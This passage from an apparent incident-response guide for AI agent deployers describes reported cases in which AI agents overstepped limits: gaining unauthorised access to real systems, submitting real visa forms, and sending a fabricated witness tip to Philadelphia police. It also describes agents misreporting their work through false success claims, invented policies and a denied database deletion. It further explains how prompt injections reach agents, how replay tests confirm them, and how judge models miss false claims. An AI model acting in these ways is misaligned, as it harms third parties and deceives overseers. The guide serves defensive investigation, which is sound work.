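Ranking alerts by consequence lets people read the most serious ones first. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 calls could do serious damage because they pay someone, delete something, change permissions or send a message outside the firm. Suppose also that 6 of the 10 bad calls are among them. The monitor would raise about 15 alerts on these 1,000 calls, and about 5 of the alerts (roughly 35%) would be real. A reviewer could read all 15 in about 45 minutes. The other 19,000 calls would produce about 194 alerts, of which fewer than 4 would be real.

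The total is still 209 alerts. If the bad calls were spread evenly, only about 4% of the alerts in the serious group would be real, the same as before. Ranking would still help, because the reviewer would read about the most damaging calls first. With so few alerts in the serious group, the harness could hold each call in it until someone had read the alert. That would delay about ten harmless calls a day, compared with 200 if it held every flagged call.

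If the firm ranks its alerts, nobody may ever read the ones at the bottom. An agent could then keep making small bad purchases for months without anyone noticing. The firm should therefore read a random sample of low-ranked alerts, and combine alerts from the same run so that patterns are easier to see.

### What a search of 481 million transcripts found

Anyone searching past runs for the same failure has to deal with more false alerts. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three incidents it found in its own test records. In each, a version of its AI model Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

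That search covered about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed another set of runs that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anyone who searches for similar cases should therefore record which runs the search left out, as well as what it found.

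Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. People could not have done this by hand, because at one minute per transcript it would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

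These figures do not give a false-alarm rate like the 1% above, because the first stage looked for internet access, which is often legitimate, not misbehaviour. It is reassuring that the scan found all four known incidents again, but four is a small sample. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of catching all four (0.5⁴).

A breakdown of flagged runs by category and severity would be more useful to a deployer who wants to know what to expect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) gives categories but not this breakdown. It describes less severe cases under four headings: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in a tool that fetches web pages. The Vietnamese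 news report *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, which draws on the Washington Post, notes that the company did not publish the number of incidents it had found. Deployers therefore cannot calculate from the categories how often such incidents occur.

### The visa applications

Anthropic's agents submitted the 20 visa applications through the public form on the US State Department's live website. The department did not process them because they were incomplete, a spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

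According to Hoefer, a model submitted a real government form instead of a practice copy. Anthropic's report includes such a case, involving an unreleased research model. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* says that either the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* adds that the model submitted the real form several times in the same evaluation.

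The link to the visa applications is plausible but unconfirmed, because Anthropic did not name the agency whose form the model submitted. The visa figures came from a separate source, the State Department, as PJ Media points out in *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed a second case that could account for some of the applications. Its Claude Haiku 4.5 model was supposed to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. Search Engine Journal reports that the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

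In both cases the agent made a call outside its task. The research model used a real website in place of a practice one, while Haiku took a step its instructions had forbidden. A reviewer who saw only the submissions would find the two cases hard to tell apart, but the traces should show a failed or closed practice page in the first case and an explicit instruction to stop in the second.

One faulty test can produce many incidents. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが"軽微な違反"をやりたい放題* explains that Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times to catch rare behaviour. This may explain why 19 of the 20 applications were filed in a single month.

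The sources disagree about when that month was. PJ Media dates the 19 applications to August 2025 and the other one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which cites the Washington Post, places all 20 in 2026, as Hoefer does. The later date has more support. According to a White House statement, Anthropic discovered the incidents it disclosed in late September 2026, so the 19 applications went unnoticed for at most about two months if the later date is right, and for more than a year if PJ Media's is.

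PJ Media quotes Anthropic as saying it found most of the cases in its October report by reviewing transcripts. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access, and later expanded to tests that deliberately used the live internet. Anthropic looked first for incidents as serious as the earlier ones, then for less serious cases.

A simple rule could have caught the practice-form case much earlier. If a test uses a practice form at a known address, the harness can block submissions to any other address and alert someone. This would cause few false alarms, because the agent has no reason to submit anything elsewhere.

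### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips to the police. The model filled in the form and submitted it. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and named a street mentioned on the page.

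The model had invented the sighting, and according to Search Engine Journal, the page did not describe a suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank. Anthropic says the transcript suggests that the model was producing example content for its task and was not trying to deceive anyone, but that further analysis may change this view. Either way, the police received a false statement that appeared to come from a witness.

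The agent's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal information and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms in general. A monitor that checked each call against this list would probably have let the tip through. The tool was suitable for filling in forms, but this call was harmful because of the text in its arguments and because the form was real. A rule against submitting anything to a live website would have been safer than a list of forbidden actions, because nobody can list every harmful form in advance.

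The police department's spam filter stopped the tip, so it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police found no evidence of unauthorised access to their systems. Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the tip on 28 September, ended the automated test responsible, and added another validation step for future tests. Police say the company informed them on 7 October and met with them the next day, but ITmedia dates the notice to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks.

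Anthropic describes the real-world impact of its October cases as minimal, which is fair for the harm found so far. However, the police tip and the visa applications did little harm because of what happened at the receiving end. No safeguard at Anthropic stopped either kind of submission. On the severity scale above, both events would score low for actual harm, but the tip would score higher for potential harm because a believable false witness could have misdirected a murder investigation.

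Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring reliably detect this kind of behaviour. It had previously done so only for some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. The wider cut-off matches the federal guidance's advice to strengthen controls before systems resume operating, and it works even though the reasons for some of the calls remain uncertain. But it also prevents Anthropic from testing its models on real websites, which was the purpose of some of these evaluations. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, thinks the disclosures are insufficient and wants the company to investigate the causes more deeply.

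## Handling a confident false statement

The false tip to the Philadelphia police was discovered because the model submitted it to a live website. If the model had put the same invented sighting in an answer to its user, the trace could have contained only normal calls.

A run that produces a confident false statement sets off no alarm. The harm comes later, when somebody relies on the statement, often somewhere the firm does not monitor. For example, a customer who wrongly reads that she has an extra week to pay will miss the deadline days after the harness marked the run as successful.

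Expert readers also miss false statements. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 in four research repositories contain 146,932 citations to works that do not exist. It also finds that moderators and journals catch only a fraction of such errors.

### Four kinds of false statement

| Kind | Example | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or source | The agent cites a court case that does not exist | An outside authority, such as the court's records |
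| Misread source | A contract allows 30 days from delivery, and the agent writes "30 days from invoice" | The saved text of the source |
| Invented rule or promise | The agent tells a customer that the firm waives late fees | The firm's policies, and the person responsible for them |
| False account of the agent's own work | The agent says it checked eleven invoices but opened seven | The trace, and the receiving system's log |

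A check for one kind of false statement can miss another. Free Law Project, a non-profit publisher of American court records, offers a tool that looks up legal citations. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that the tool shows whether a case exists but not whether it supports the point, which takes a careful read. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in US cases. Invented citations made up 53%, misdescribed real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. A tool that only confirmed that each case existed could have missed almost half of these errors.

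An agent with access to real sources can still misread them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieved documents before answering.

A firm may have to honour a rule or promise that its agent invented. An agent's false account of its own work can conceal other failures, as when the Replit agent denied deleting a database.

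### Checking one claim at a time

A reviewer who judges an answer as a whole can easily miss one false sentence among several true ones. Checking each claim separately is safer.

1. Save the output exactly as the recipient saw it, and split it into claims that could each be true or false independently. "We refunded you because you paid twice" contains two.
2. Beside each claim, copy the retrieved passage or tool result that it should rest on.
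3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Unsupported means that nothing in the trace settles it either way.
4. List everyone who received the output, including other software and other agents.
5. Find out what each of them did with it.

Suppose a customer, Harlow, pays an invoice twice, and an employee asks the agent to refund £480 and let Harlow know. The agent emails Harlow: "You paid invoice 2207 twice. We have refunded £480 today. Refunds usually take three working days."

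| Claim | Evidence in the trace | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow paid invoice 2207 twice | The payment search returned two payments of £480 | Supported |
| The firm refunded £480 today | The refund call returned "declined", and the agent made no other refund call | Contradicted |
| Refunds usually take three working days | Nothing the agent read mentions how long refunds take | Unsupported |

Before anyone writes to Harlow, an employee should check the bank's records, because a tool can report a failure wrongly. Suppose the bank confirms that no money left the account. The employee then finds that the email went to Harlow's bookkeeper, who has already entered £480 as received. The harness also copied the agent's summary into the customer database, and a colleague closed the request after reading it. Because of the false sentence, Harlow's accounts are now wrong and the refund is no longer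 on the firm's list of unfinished work.

An unsupported claim may still be true. The model could have learned from its training data that bank transfers often take three days, so the reviewer should look for an outside source before calling the claim false. A supported claim can also be wrong if the source is out of date or somebody has tampered with it.

This method misses omissions. If the agent had written only "I submitted your refund request", the claim would have been supported, but Harlow would still have expected the money. The reviewer should also ask what the recipient needed to know. Hicks mentions a similar problem in legal work, where AI-written briefs sometimes drop strong arguments that appeared in earlier filings.

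### How often agents report success falsely

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model does when a tool returns nothing usable. In a typical item, a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns garbled text. The main experiment gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 such items, with an instruction to base its answer on the tool's result. In 14.1% of cases, the model either stated a value it did not have or gave a false reason for not giving one.

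The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported the failure. It was 0% when the tool returned an error and 45.3% when the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out. A deployer could therefore have the harness convert every "ok" without a usable value into an error. Sethi and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it.

In one test, an extra instruction told the model to write a status line, OK or FAILED, before each answer. The rate of false statements fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. But every tool call in the test failed, so the result does not show how often the model would write FAILED after a successful call. The main results also come from a single 2025 model. A related model labelled the answers, and one person checked a sample of 30.

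Agents can falsely claim success even when a tool call has plainly failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a failed tool call and collected 3,600 responses to 100 invented tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses.

This seems to conflict with the 0% that Sethi and colleagues found for visible errors, but much of the difference probably comes from the users' requests. Some requests in Zhu and colleagues' test demanded a definite choice or asked the model to hide the failure. The first three models tested produced false success in 85% of responses to forced-choice tasks, but in almost none of their responses to neutral and urgent requests. The tasks also differed between kinds of request, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Deployers should still look closely at any standing instruction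 that tells an agent to always give an answer.

A general instruction to be open about failures lowered the overall rate to 9.3%. Requiring four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) lowered it to 0.8%. This test also had no working tools for comparison, and most tasks took only one step.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined longer tasks, using 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models. The simulation's final state showed whether each agent had done its task. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with a false claim of success (36% of failures and about 6% of all runs). The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model whose written reasoning often included arguments that an action should have worked, without a check that it had.

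Nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks came with a false claim of success, compared with only 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the result independently, which may have led the agents to make fewer false claims, but Advani had only one set of tasks of that kind and cautions against treating this as the cause.

### How well automated checkers find them

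Many firms use a second AI model, called a judge, to read a run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani measured judges with AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best of five judges scored 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success.

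A much simpler program, which learned word patterns from labelled runs, scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. Suppose agents claim success at the end of 1,000 runs, and 70 of the claims are false. By Advani's figures, a reviewer who read the 100 runs the program ranked most suspicious would catch about 50 of the 70.

Advani also reports that, when each method flags 10% of runs, the program finds 72% of false claims and the best judge only 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap. The published precision figures imply that about 7% of the program's test runs contained false claims, compared with nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could have caught only about 21% of the false claims. The program is still clearly better on AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of runs that contain false claims.

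The program does not transfer well, though. It scored at most about 0.7 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, and it needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome to recover. Deployers would have to train it on their own runs.

Finding where a false statement began is harder still. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 693 runs, 443 of which had produced a wrong answer that looked plausible. The best model identified the step responsible in 41.1% of cases. For errors in using tools, the five commercial models averaged 11.6%, not far above the 7.2% expected from guessing. The researchers had removed runs on which four AI judges fully agreed, so ordinary cases should be easier. But a reviewer should still read the step an AI model names before accepting its diagnosis.

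For claims about completed actions, ordinary code can often do better than any of these checkers. The harness can block a message about a refund unless the refund tool has returned success, and it can copy the amount and reference number from the tool's result. Deployers still need people or AI models to check claims that have no matching tool result, such as explanations and statements of policy.

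### Air Canada and Cursor

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a discount rule that the airline's chatbot had invented. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal held the company responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that a correct policy page may not protect a firm from liability for a false answer elsewhere on its site.

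Cursor, an AI coding assistant, had a similar problem in April 2025, after users were logged out when they switched devices. A support bot that signed its emails "Sam" replied that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Fortune reports that no such policy existed.

Users on Reddit took the answer as official, and several said they were cancelling. dev.ua reports that a Cursor representative corrected the statement on Reddit three hours later, and that co-founder Michael Truell apologised afterwards. The case is now listed in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports.

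The bot's reply also gave a false explanation for a real fault. The firm needs two entries in its case file, one for the invented policy and one for the logouts. Otherwise, it may correct the false claim about the policy and leave the logouts unexplained. It should also search its sent mail for the same claim, because a correction on Reddit won't reach every customer who was emailed the claim.

### False citations in court

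Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. Fabrications that nobody noticed are therefore missing, and the total cannot give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

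The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis of 20 models that supports his explanation, although the analysis has not been peer reviewed. The figures for recent quarters may still rise as he adds cases. The count could also fall if AI models made fewer obvious errors and more subtle ones, since courts would notice fewer errors.

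In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, partly because they had defended the false material instead of promptly correcting it. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fabricated opinion.

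### Correcting what has spread

Those letters are a good model for a deployer. A correction should go to everyone who received the false statement and to anyone it misrepresented. It should state what was wrong, what is true and what the reader may need to undo. In the refund example, the firm would tell Harlow's bookkeeper that it had not sent the £480, say when it would, and ask her to reverse her entry. If the agent made a promise, someone with authority must first decide whether to honour it, which may cost less than a dispute.

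A person should check the correction against the evidence before it goes out. Masnick reported on the news site Techdirt in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

The firm should also replace the original output or mark it as false wherever people can still open it. Otherwise the error stays in circulation. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit that found invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of them.

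Withdrawing a document may not be enough if somebody has already acted on it. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which a law clerk used an AI tool to draft a restraining order that cited a nonexistent decision and invented people. In October 2026 an appeals court vacated the later injunction and moved the case to another judge. A deployer may likewise have to reopen a decision, such as rejecting a claim or closing an account, if it relied on a false answer.

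Other agents may also have copied the statement. If the invoice agent has saved "Harlow refunded £480" in its notes, its next run may reject Harlow's genuine request for the money. Someone should remove the statement from the agent's memory, the customer database and any shared document store. Search indexes often keep their own copies, so deleting the file may leave the text available to agents. The team should keep one copy as evidence where agents cannot read it.

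A search for the exact sentence will miss paraphrases. The trace lists which runs read the false text, so a reviewer can check the outputs of those runs. Afterwards, someone should ask the agent the original question in a new session. If the false answer comes back, either a copy remains or the agent has made the same error again.

### When to open an incident record

A busy agent may make more small mistakes than anyone could investigate. If an employee spots a wrong date in a draft and fixes it, the firm only needs to add the mistake to a count of quality errors. The firm should open an incident record if the false statement caused harm, or could foreseeably have caused harm if the reader hadn't happened to notice it.

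The firm should record some false statements even if nobody has relied on them yet. These include false claims to have completed a payment, a deletion or a safety check, because people use such claims to decide whether to look further. They also include invented rules or promises that reached a customer. The firm should also open a record when small errors share a pattern. Five answers with the same wrong refund period, for example, suggest a faulty document or instruction that will keep producing the error, rather than a single slip.

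To count an agent's false statements, a firm needs to check a random sample of outputs regularly, because people report only the errors they notice. Suppose a firm checks 200 of its agent's 20,000 monthly outputs and finds no false statements. If 1.5% of all outputs contained one, the sample would still miss them all about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). So even with a clean sample, there could plausibly be up to about 300 outputs containing false statements that month. The firm should check every output in which a false statement could do serious damage, and use the sample to monitor the rest.

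## Handling a suspected prompt injection

The invoice firm has found a PDF with a hidden line containing the account number that the agent entered for Harlow. Its case file lists injected text as the likely cause. If that is right, the firm has to tell the agent's supplier and check every other run that read the PDF. Otherwise, the agent is changing bank details for some other reason, and removing the PDF won't stop it.

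### How injected text reaches an agent

| Route | How the text gets in | Where an investigator can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, or a visitor who posts there, adds instructions for AI systems | The page as the harness received it, including its code |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address can send one | The saved message, including parts that a mail program hides |
| Document | A customer or supplier attaches a file | The text that the harness extracted from the file |
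| Tool description | A tool's supplier, or someone who has tampered with the tool, writes instructions into it | The saved version of the description |
| Memory | An earlier run copied the text into the agent's notes | The note, and the trace of the run that wrote it |

A prompt injection may work without any direct input from the user, as Gavish points out in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026).

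Most injections on the web are invisible to a person who opens the page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code or the headers a web server sends with it. Only 236 were visible when the researchers checked.

### Why a strange action is not proof

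Agents do strange things for many reasons besides prompt injection. Ezell and colleagues list unclear requests, conflicting instructions, missing information and unavailable tools among the possible causes of incidents. They also describe how xAI's chatbot Grok brought up a political topic in unrelated conversations in May 2025. This could have looked like an injection from outside the company, but xAI traced it to a change in Grok's system prompt. The web page that led Claude to send a false tip to the Philadelphia police was an ordinary page with a form for witnesses.

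Finding injected text in the trace doesn't prove that it caused the incident, because models usually ignore such text. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four different formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Summarising is an easy task and the models had no tools, so the rate for working agents could be quite different. Still, a run can easily contain an injection and an unrelated mistake.

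### From suspicion to a finding

Responders should first stop the agent, preserve the trace and revoke credentials, as they would for any unexpected tool call. The investigation then has five steps.

1. Preserve the exact text and its source. The firm should save what the harness received, with the time and the sender or address. It can't count on finding the text again later. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages about three months after the October 2025 crawl that supplied most of them, about 34% of the injections in ordinary page elements had gone.
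2. Find the first step at which the agent's behaviour changed. This may come before the harmful call. If the agent changed the bank details at step 9 but started looking for the account-editing tool at step 6, then only text that it had read before step 6 can have started the change.
3. Compare the action with what the text asked for. A distinctive match, such as an account number that appears nowhere else in the run, counts for much more than a general one. An agent that deletes a file after reading an instruction to praise a product has probably deleted it for another reason.
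4. Find other runs that read the same text. The search should cover the wording as well as the address or file name, because people reuse injections. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. Runs that read the text and behaved normally belong in the file too, since they indicate how often it works.
5. Replay the run with and without the passage, then set the status.

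| Status | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Suspected | The agent acted strangely after it may have read text that tried to instruct it |
| Confirmed | The firm has the exact text. The trace shows that the model received it before the behaviour changed, and the action matches what the text asked for. In replays, the agent takes the action clearly more often with the text than without it |
| Ruled out | A complete trace shows that the model never received the text, or received it only after the behaviour changed. Or the firm has demonstrated another cause that fully explains the action |

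Many suspected cases will never be confirmed or ruled out, for instance because the supplier has withdrawn the model. The confidence field can still read "likely". The firm shouldn't mark a case "confirmed" just to close it, particularly because whether there was an injection determines whether the action was "uninstructed" under the federal definition of a control incident.

The status applies to one passage and one action, so confirming that the hidden line caused the change of bank details would not explain the email to Harlow.

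### Replaying the run with and without the passage

The replay has to run in an isolated copy of the system, with no real credentials and no outside connections. Mock tools record each call and return the results saved in the trace. The agent may take different steps in the replay, so the mock database also needs to return results for searches the agent didn't make in the original run.

In one set of replays the PDF contains the hidden line, and in the other it contains a harmless line of similar length in the same place. Everything else stays the same, including the format in which the model receives the document, because format can matter a great deal. In Khodayari and colleagues' trials, models followed 3.9% of injections when they received a page as plain text and 0.2% when they received the raw server response, although some of that gap was because the raw pages were too long for some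 models to process.

The firm should decide what to count before it starts the replays. Here it should count any change to Harlow's bank details. If it counted only changes that entered the suspicious account number, it would almost never count one in the replays without the line, because the number wouldn't be there to copy.

In this example the agent changes the details in 14 of 20 replays with the line and in 1 of 20 without it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the line made no difference. In that case, the 15 replays with a change would be a random selection from all 40. There are C(40,15) ways to choose 15 from 40, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The test counts the selections that put 14 or all 15 in the group with the line:

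`p = [C(20,14) × C(20,1) + C(20,15) × C(20,0)] / C(40,15) ≈ 0.00002`

A result like this would occur by chance only about once in 50,000 times. The agent also made the change once without the line, which suggests that the line caused about 13 of the 14 changes.

Other results are much less clear.

| Changes with the line | Changes without it | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.002% |
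| 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4.6% |
| 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 30% |
| 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1.6% |

These figures are one-sided, so they count only gaps in the suspected direction. A two-sided test would double them. With 3 against 1, the firm can't tell whether the line triples the rate or has no effect. The last row has the same rates with five times as many replays, and its evidence is fairly good. An inconclusive result is therefore a reason to run more replays, provided the firm fixes the new number in advance and doesn't stop when the result looks convincing.

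A result of zero in 20 replays also needs caution, because it does not rule out an injection that succeeded once among hundreds of runs. If an agent obeys a passage 4% of the time, close to the plain-text rate above, there is a 44% chance that it will not obey the passage in any of the 20 replays (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44).

Testing many passages makes it more likely that the firm will blame a harmless one. If the agent read ten documents and the firm accepts any p-value below 5%, it has up to a 40% chance of blaming at least one harmless document (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The firm should choose its main suspect from the trace before testing, or demand stronger evidence from each test.

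Replays are less conclusive if the supplier has updated the model since the incident. A result of 14 against 1 then shows that the line can steer a related model, which supports the suspicion but doesn't confirm it. A result of 1 against 1 may only mean that the update fixed the weakness. The firm should ask whether the supplier can still run the old version. It should also alternate replays with and without the line, and check the model version returned each time. If all the replays with the line ran before an update and all the others ran after it, the update could account for the whole difference.

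The test relies on the versions, settings, retrieved text and tool results saved in the trace. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for its May workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warns that forensics on agents "collapse without a reproducibility envelope captured before the incident".

### CoSAI's playbook

CoSAI includes a sample playbook for prompt injection in its framework. It uses CACAO, a standard format for security procedures that people or software can carry out. The steps are:

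1. Software scans users' inputs, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns.
2. If it finds none, the playbook ends.
3. If it finds one, the response depends on where the text came from. For a user's input, the team suspends the session and a person reviews the history of prompts. For web content, the team filters, re-ranks or removes the retrieved documents. For the agent's configuration, the team takes the agent offline and starts a security review.
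4. The security operations centre receives an alert with the trace.
5. Someone records the full event in a register of threats.

Dividing suspected injections by source is useful because each source needs a different response. Suspending a user's session does little if the injected text is on a shared web page that other sessions are reading. An agent with a compromised configuration can't be trusted with any task, so it makes sense to take it offline.

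A deployer should change several things in the playbook before relying on it. The procedure starts with a scan for known patterns and ends if the scan finds nothing. If an attacker used unfamiliar wording, there would be no further investigation, even if the agent had just changed a customer's bank details. A strange action by the agent should be enough to start the procedure. The web branch removes the suspect text but doesn't check what the agent has already done, and no branch looks for other runs that read the text. The playbook also has no step for checking whether the text caused anything.

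CoSAI's general guidance recommends making forensic copies before containment, but the playbook has no step for this. Someone who followed the playbook literally could remove the retrieved document before anyone had saved a copy.

### Keeping the text away from other AI systems

A case file can expose an AI system to injected text, just as a log can. If the firm uses an AI system to sort reports and someone pastes the injected text into the description field, the system will read it. This accident is likely because CoSAI recommends using AI to summarise evidence and draft incident reports. The reports come from outside, so an attacker could also submit one that contains an injection.

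The suspected passage should be kept in a restricted store that no AI system can search, except the isolated one used for replays. The case file needs only a reference to the passage, its hash, and a neutral description such as "hidden line asking the reader to replace bank details". Staff should not paste the passage into emails, chat or tickets, since AI assistants often index all of these. An AI system that sorts reports should only be able to suggest a category, and a person should approve any decision to lower a severity rating or close a case.

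The firm also has to clean the agent's memory. Under CoSAI's separate playbook for memory attacks, the firm first suspends access to the suspicious entries and isolates the session. Analysts receive a snapshot of the memory along with the trace, compare the entries with earlier harmless ones, and then delete or relabel the bad ones. If the attack has affected how the agent plans, they reset or retrain it.

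Deleting the note that contains the injected sentence may not be enough, because the agent could have read it in a later run and saved a conclusion in its own words, such as "Harlow's account number changed in October". If the log of memory reads and writes is too incomplete to show whether this happened, restoring the memory from a copy made before the agent first read the injected sentence is safer, although some useful notes will be lost.

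### EchoLeak as a reporting case

The invoice firm can remove the PDF, but only the supplier can make the model or harness more resistant. The firm should report the injection to the supplier privately, because publishing a working injection would let others use it before a fix exists. The supplier needs the exact text of the injection, the versions, the settings and the replay counts. CoSAI advises removing personal data from incident reports. The firm should ask for a secure way to send the text instead of putting it in the body of an email.

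EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email extract private data, shows how long reporting and fixing a prompt injection flaw can take. Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months studying how Copilot worked, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). They found the flaw in January 2025 and contacted Microsoft's Security Response Center. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. It finalised the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim waited until the fix was complete before publishing its research on 11 June.

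Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was very slow for such a flaw. He said this was partly because the problem was new, and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. A deployer who reports an injection may have the same difficulty, and a team unfamiliar with the problem would find it easier to act on a replay result of 14 against 1 than on a description of odd behaviour.

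The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to the record reproduced by GCVE (2025), the number was reserved on 9 April, two months before publication. In the same record, Microsoft rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5 (high). Microsoft assumed that an attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, while the database assumed neither. A deployer whose policy sets deadlines by severity should therefore specify whose score it uses.

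No source reports harm to a customer. Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. CISA's entry in the CVE record lists exploitation as "none". Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive there was no evidence that anyone had targeted customers, although Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk until shortly before publication.

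A lack of customer complaints would prove little here. The attack required no click, and Gruss explained to Goldman that Copilot would hide where the instructions came from, so a user could not trace what had happened. A search of Microsoft's own logs would be the best evidence, but in its statement to Goldman, Microsoft did not say whether it had made one. So "no known exploitation" is the safer wording for a case file.

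Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service, so customers did not have to install anything. But they could not protect themselves during the months before publication, which is a drawback of private disclosure. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, concludes that no single defence is enough and recommends several layers, including controls on what outside text can reach and checks on what the system sends out.

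### What scans of the web have found

Evidence from 2026 shows that people are planting prompt injections, but there is much less evidence on whether the injections work. In the general web crawl that supplied part of their data, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 per million. The true rate is probably higher, because they searched for known phrases and could miss disguised, indirect or non-English text. The crawl also underrepresents pages behind logins, and it contains no private emails or customers' PDFs.

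Many of the injections had purposes other than theft. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. Google searched the same public archive and found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of mostly unsophisticated attempts to steal data or delete files. Its count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could be from a very small base.

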